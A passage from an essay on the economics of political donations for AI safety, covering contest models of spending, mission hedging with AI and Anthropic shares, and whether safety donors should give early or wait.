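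Growth in both funds helps the safety side afford a serious campaign if such a campaign costs a fixed amount, but not if the cost is whatever it takes to be heard over the other side.

Another kind of model uses the gap between the two budgets instead of their ratio. Suppose each extra $1 million in the safety side's lead adds 0.39 percentage points to its chance of winning. If both funds grow fivefold, its lead grows from $9 million to $45 million, its chance rises from about 54 to 68 percent, and another dollar still adds as much as before. Corchón finds such models problematic because the chance of winning can depend on whether one counts in dollars or cents. The ratio also seems a better guide for advertising. Rivals who bid for the same airtime push up its price, so a $45 million lead might buy little more than a $9 million lead did before.

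### Mission hedging when others hold the same shares

Mission hedging started with foundations that oppose an industry. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, models a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity such as smoking. The foundation chooses its investments, an unexpected event changes both smoking rates and tobacco profits, and then it spends what it has. If it holds tobacco shares, it has the most money when the most people smoke.

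Roth Tran shows that this can help if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is larger. A campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit meets this condition, because the same budget helps more people when more people smoke. The condition also holds when each stage of a problem does more harm than the one before, as when losing the last part of a species' habitat does far more harm than losing the first.

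The foundation in her model has no political opponent, although more smoking would also give tobacco companies more money for lobbying. She does note that if investors expect more smoking to bring a larger campaign against it, tobacco shares will rise less, which weakens the hedge. She also warns that the foundation's employees might work less hard against an industry whose shares pay their salaries. She described the approach to the American Economic Association as "a specific strategy for specific foundations."

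Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, extended the idea to AI companies, careers and government budgets. He thought it could work for AI if progress was gradual enough for donors to sell their shares and spend the money in time. He also assumed that buying listed shares barely helps the companies, because other investors would otherwise own those shares.

In his numerical example, a $1 million endowment in fossil-fuel shares earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while an ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Each dollar does ten times as much good if warming is severe. If both outcomes are equally likely, the fossil-fuel shares do about 11 percent more good despite earning less on average.

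A richer fossil-fuel lobby could reverse this result by making donations less effective. If a dollar did less than four times as much good under severe warming, the ordinary portfolio would be better. Hillebrandt mentions counter-lobbying as a danger for investors who jointly try to drive down a company's share price, but leaves it out of his calculations. He does accept that money might become less useful if a problem gets so bad that it is too late to act.

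Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, tested mission hedging for AI in 2022 by comparing AI-related shares with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. In his main model, the value of another dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, but the diversified portfolio still usually did better. In another version, fast progress also left less time for investments to grow, and hedging did worse under every plausible assumption he tried.

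One reason was that shares followed AI progress only loosely. Between 2008 and 2021, semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with improvements on AI tests, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another reason was that borrowing raised the return AI shares had to equal. If the diversified portfolio earned five percentage points more a year on average, AI shares would have to beat their own average by five points to keep up, even in a world of fast progress.

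In some versions, hedging still beat a portfolio of global shares and bonds. A correlation of 0.3 was enough if the pace of AI progress was fairly unpredictable, but hedging needed 0.5 if progress was steadier. Dickens thought 0.5 was about the highest correlation anyone could achieve. He gave a 70 percent chance that safety donors should not move more money into a hedge.

Dickens's data are now old. No frontier lab was publicly traded in 2022, and Anthropic's shares are probably a more direct bet on AI than chip shares were. Dickens also thought that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge. But his model assumes a donor who starts with no hedge, whereas most of an Anthropic employee's wealth may already be in AI.

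Dickens leaves out political opponents, as Roth Tran and Hillebrandt do in their calculations. To see how much this matters, suppose AI shares have a one-third chance of doubling and a two-thirds chance of halving, so on average they neither gain nor lose. A donor can hold $1 million in cash or in AI shares, and will give it away once the outcome is clear. The table uses the contest model with r = 1 and the same starting funds of $63 million and $54 million.

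| Whose political money rises and falls with AI shares? | The donor should hold AI shares if the stakes in a boom, compared with a crash, are more than |
|---|---|
| Nobody else's | 1.0 times as high |
| Only the industry side's | 0.9 times as high |
| Both sides' | 4.0 times as high |
| Only other safety donors' | 4.4 times as high |

If both sides' funds rise and fall with AI shares, the donor's million in cash adds 0.20 points in a boom and 0.79 in a crash, when everyone else has less money. The same million in AI shares adds 0.39 points either way. Cash is therefore the better choice unless the stakes are at least four times as high in a boom as in a crash.

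The main problem for a safety donor is that other safety donors hold the same hedge. Opponents matter little here because the two sides start with similar amounts, but they matter more if they start far ahead. On the broadest count of 2026 money, the industry side has more than three times as much as the safety side, and the second row's figure rises from 0.9 to 2.1.

Whether AI shares are a good hedge therefore depends largely on what a crash would mean. If it meant that AI mattered less than people had feared, the stakes could easily be ten times higher in a boom than in a crash, well above the fourfold threshold. If it only delayed dangerous AI, the stakes might differ by less than that, in which case a donor would want cash.

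Anthropic's shares could be a poor hedge even for a donor who expects the stakes to rise. The shares should do best if Anthropic beats its competitors. A donor who considers Anthropic the most careful lab would worry less in that case, and more if a reckless competitor took the lead and Anthropic's shares fell.

### Give early or wait?

One argument for giving early is that other donors will soon have more money to give. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) considered drawing on his savings to give more than his usual 50 percent. He expected Anthropic's employees to have billions of dollars for causes like his, so his own money would go further before theirs arrived. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before a large grantmaker began to fund it. He also recognised that Anthropic could fail or take a long time to go public, and that its employees might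 prefer other causes.

The first two of those risks have mostly passed. Kaufman cited a prediction market forecast that Anthropic would list around June 2027, and a possible valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months sooner, at five times that value.

But much of the new money can't pay for politics. The essay *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* expects the OpenAI foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees to make about $50 billion a year available for charity. Kaufman's argument is therefore stronger for a donor deciding when to support a research charity than for one deciding when to support Public First. Political groups could still be short of money after charities have more than they can use.

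The strongest reason to make political gifts early is that their effects can last. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who led work on Colorado's and California's AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. They can work on federal bills from January 2027, well before most of the new money could help elect anyone else. Early gifts can also pay for experienced staff, without whom a network might waste a much larger sum later.

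The case for waiting is that a donor's shares may grow faster than the two sides' funds. Waiting is better if the growth in the donor's shares, multiplied by the growth in the stakes, exceeds the factor by which a dollar's effect falls.

In February 2026, a $1 million donation would have added about 0.41 points at r = 1, based on the totals that the networks had announced by then. By June, the same amount would have added only 0.30 points. But $1 million of Anthropic shares at the February price was worth up to $2.5 million by June, enough to add about 0.75 points. If the stakes were the same in both months, waiting could have nearly doubled the donor's influence.

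That calculation relies on hindsight, and employees who kept their shares in February may not have been able to sell them in June. If the shares had fallen by half, the donor would have lost most of her influence by waiting. Money that arrived in late June would also have been too late to help Bores.

Waiting also lets donors learn which candidates are running, which bills have a chance of passing and whether AI is becoming more dangerous. They can't take back a gift if they later learn that it went to the wrong place. A donor who wants to wait without risking a crash in her shares can sell them now and decide later where to give the cash.

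The best timing also depends on how much the donor can give. Someone with modest savings in cash has little to gain from waiting, since the cash will grow slowly while other safety donors get richer. An Anthropic founder could give so much that the first few million dollars would do far more good than the last few million. In a contest like 2026's, a $200 million gift would raise the safety side's chance of winning by about 29 percentage points at r = 1. Two gifts of $100 million, in two similar elections with equal stakes, would raise it by about 21 points in each.
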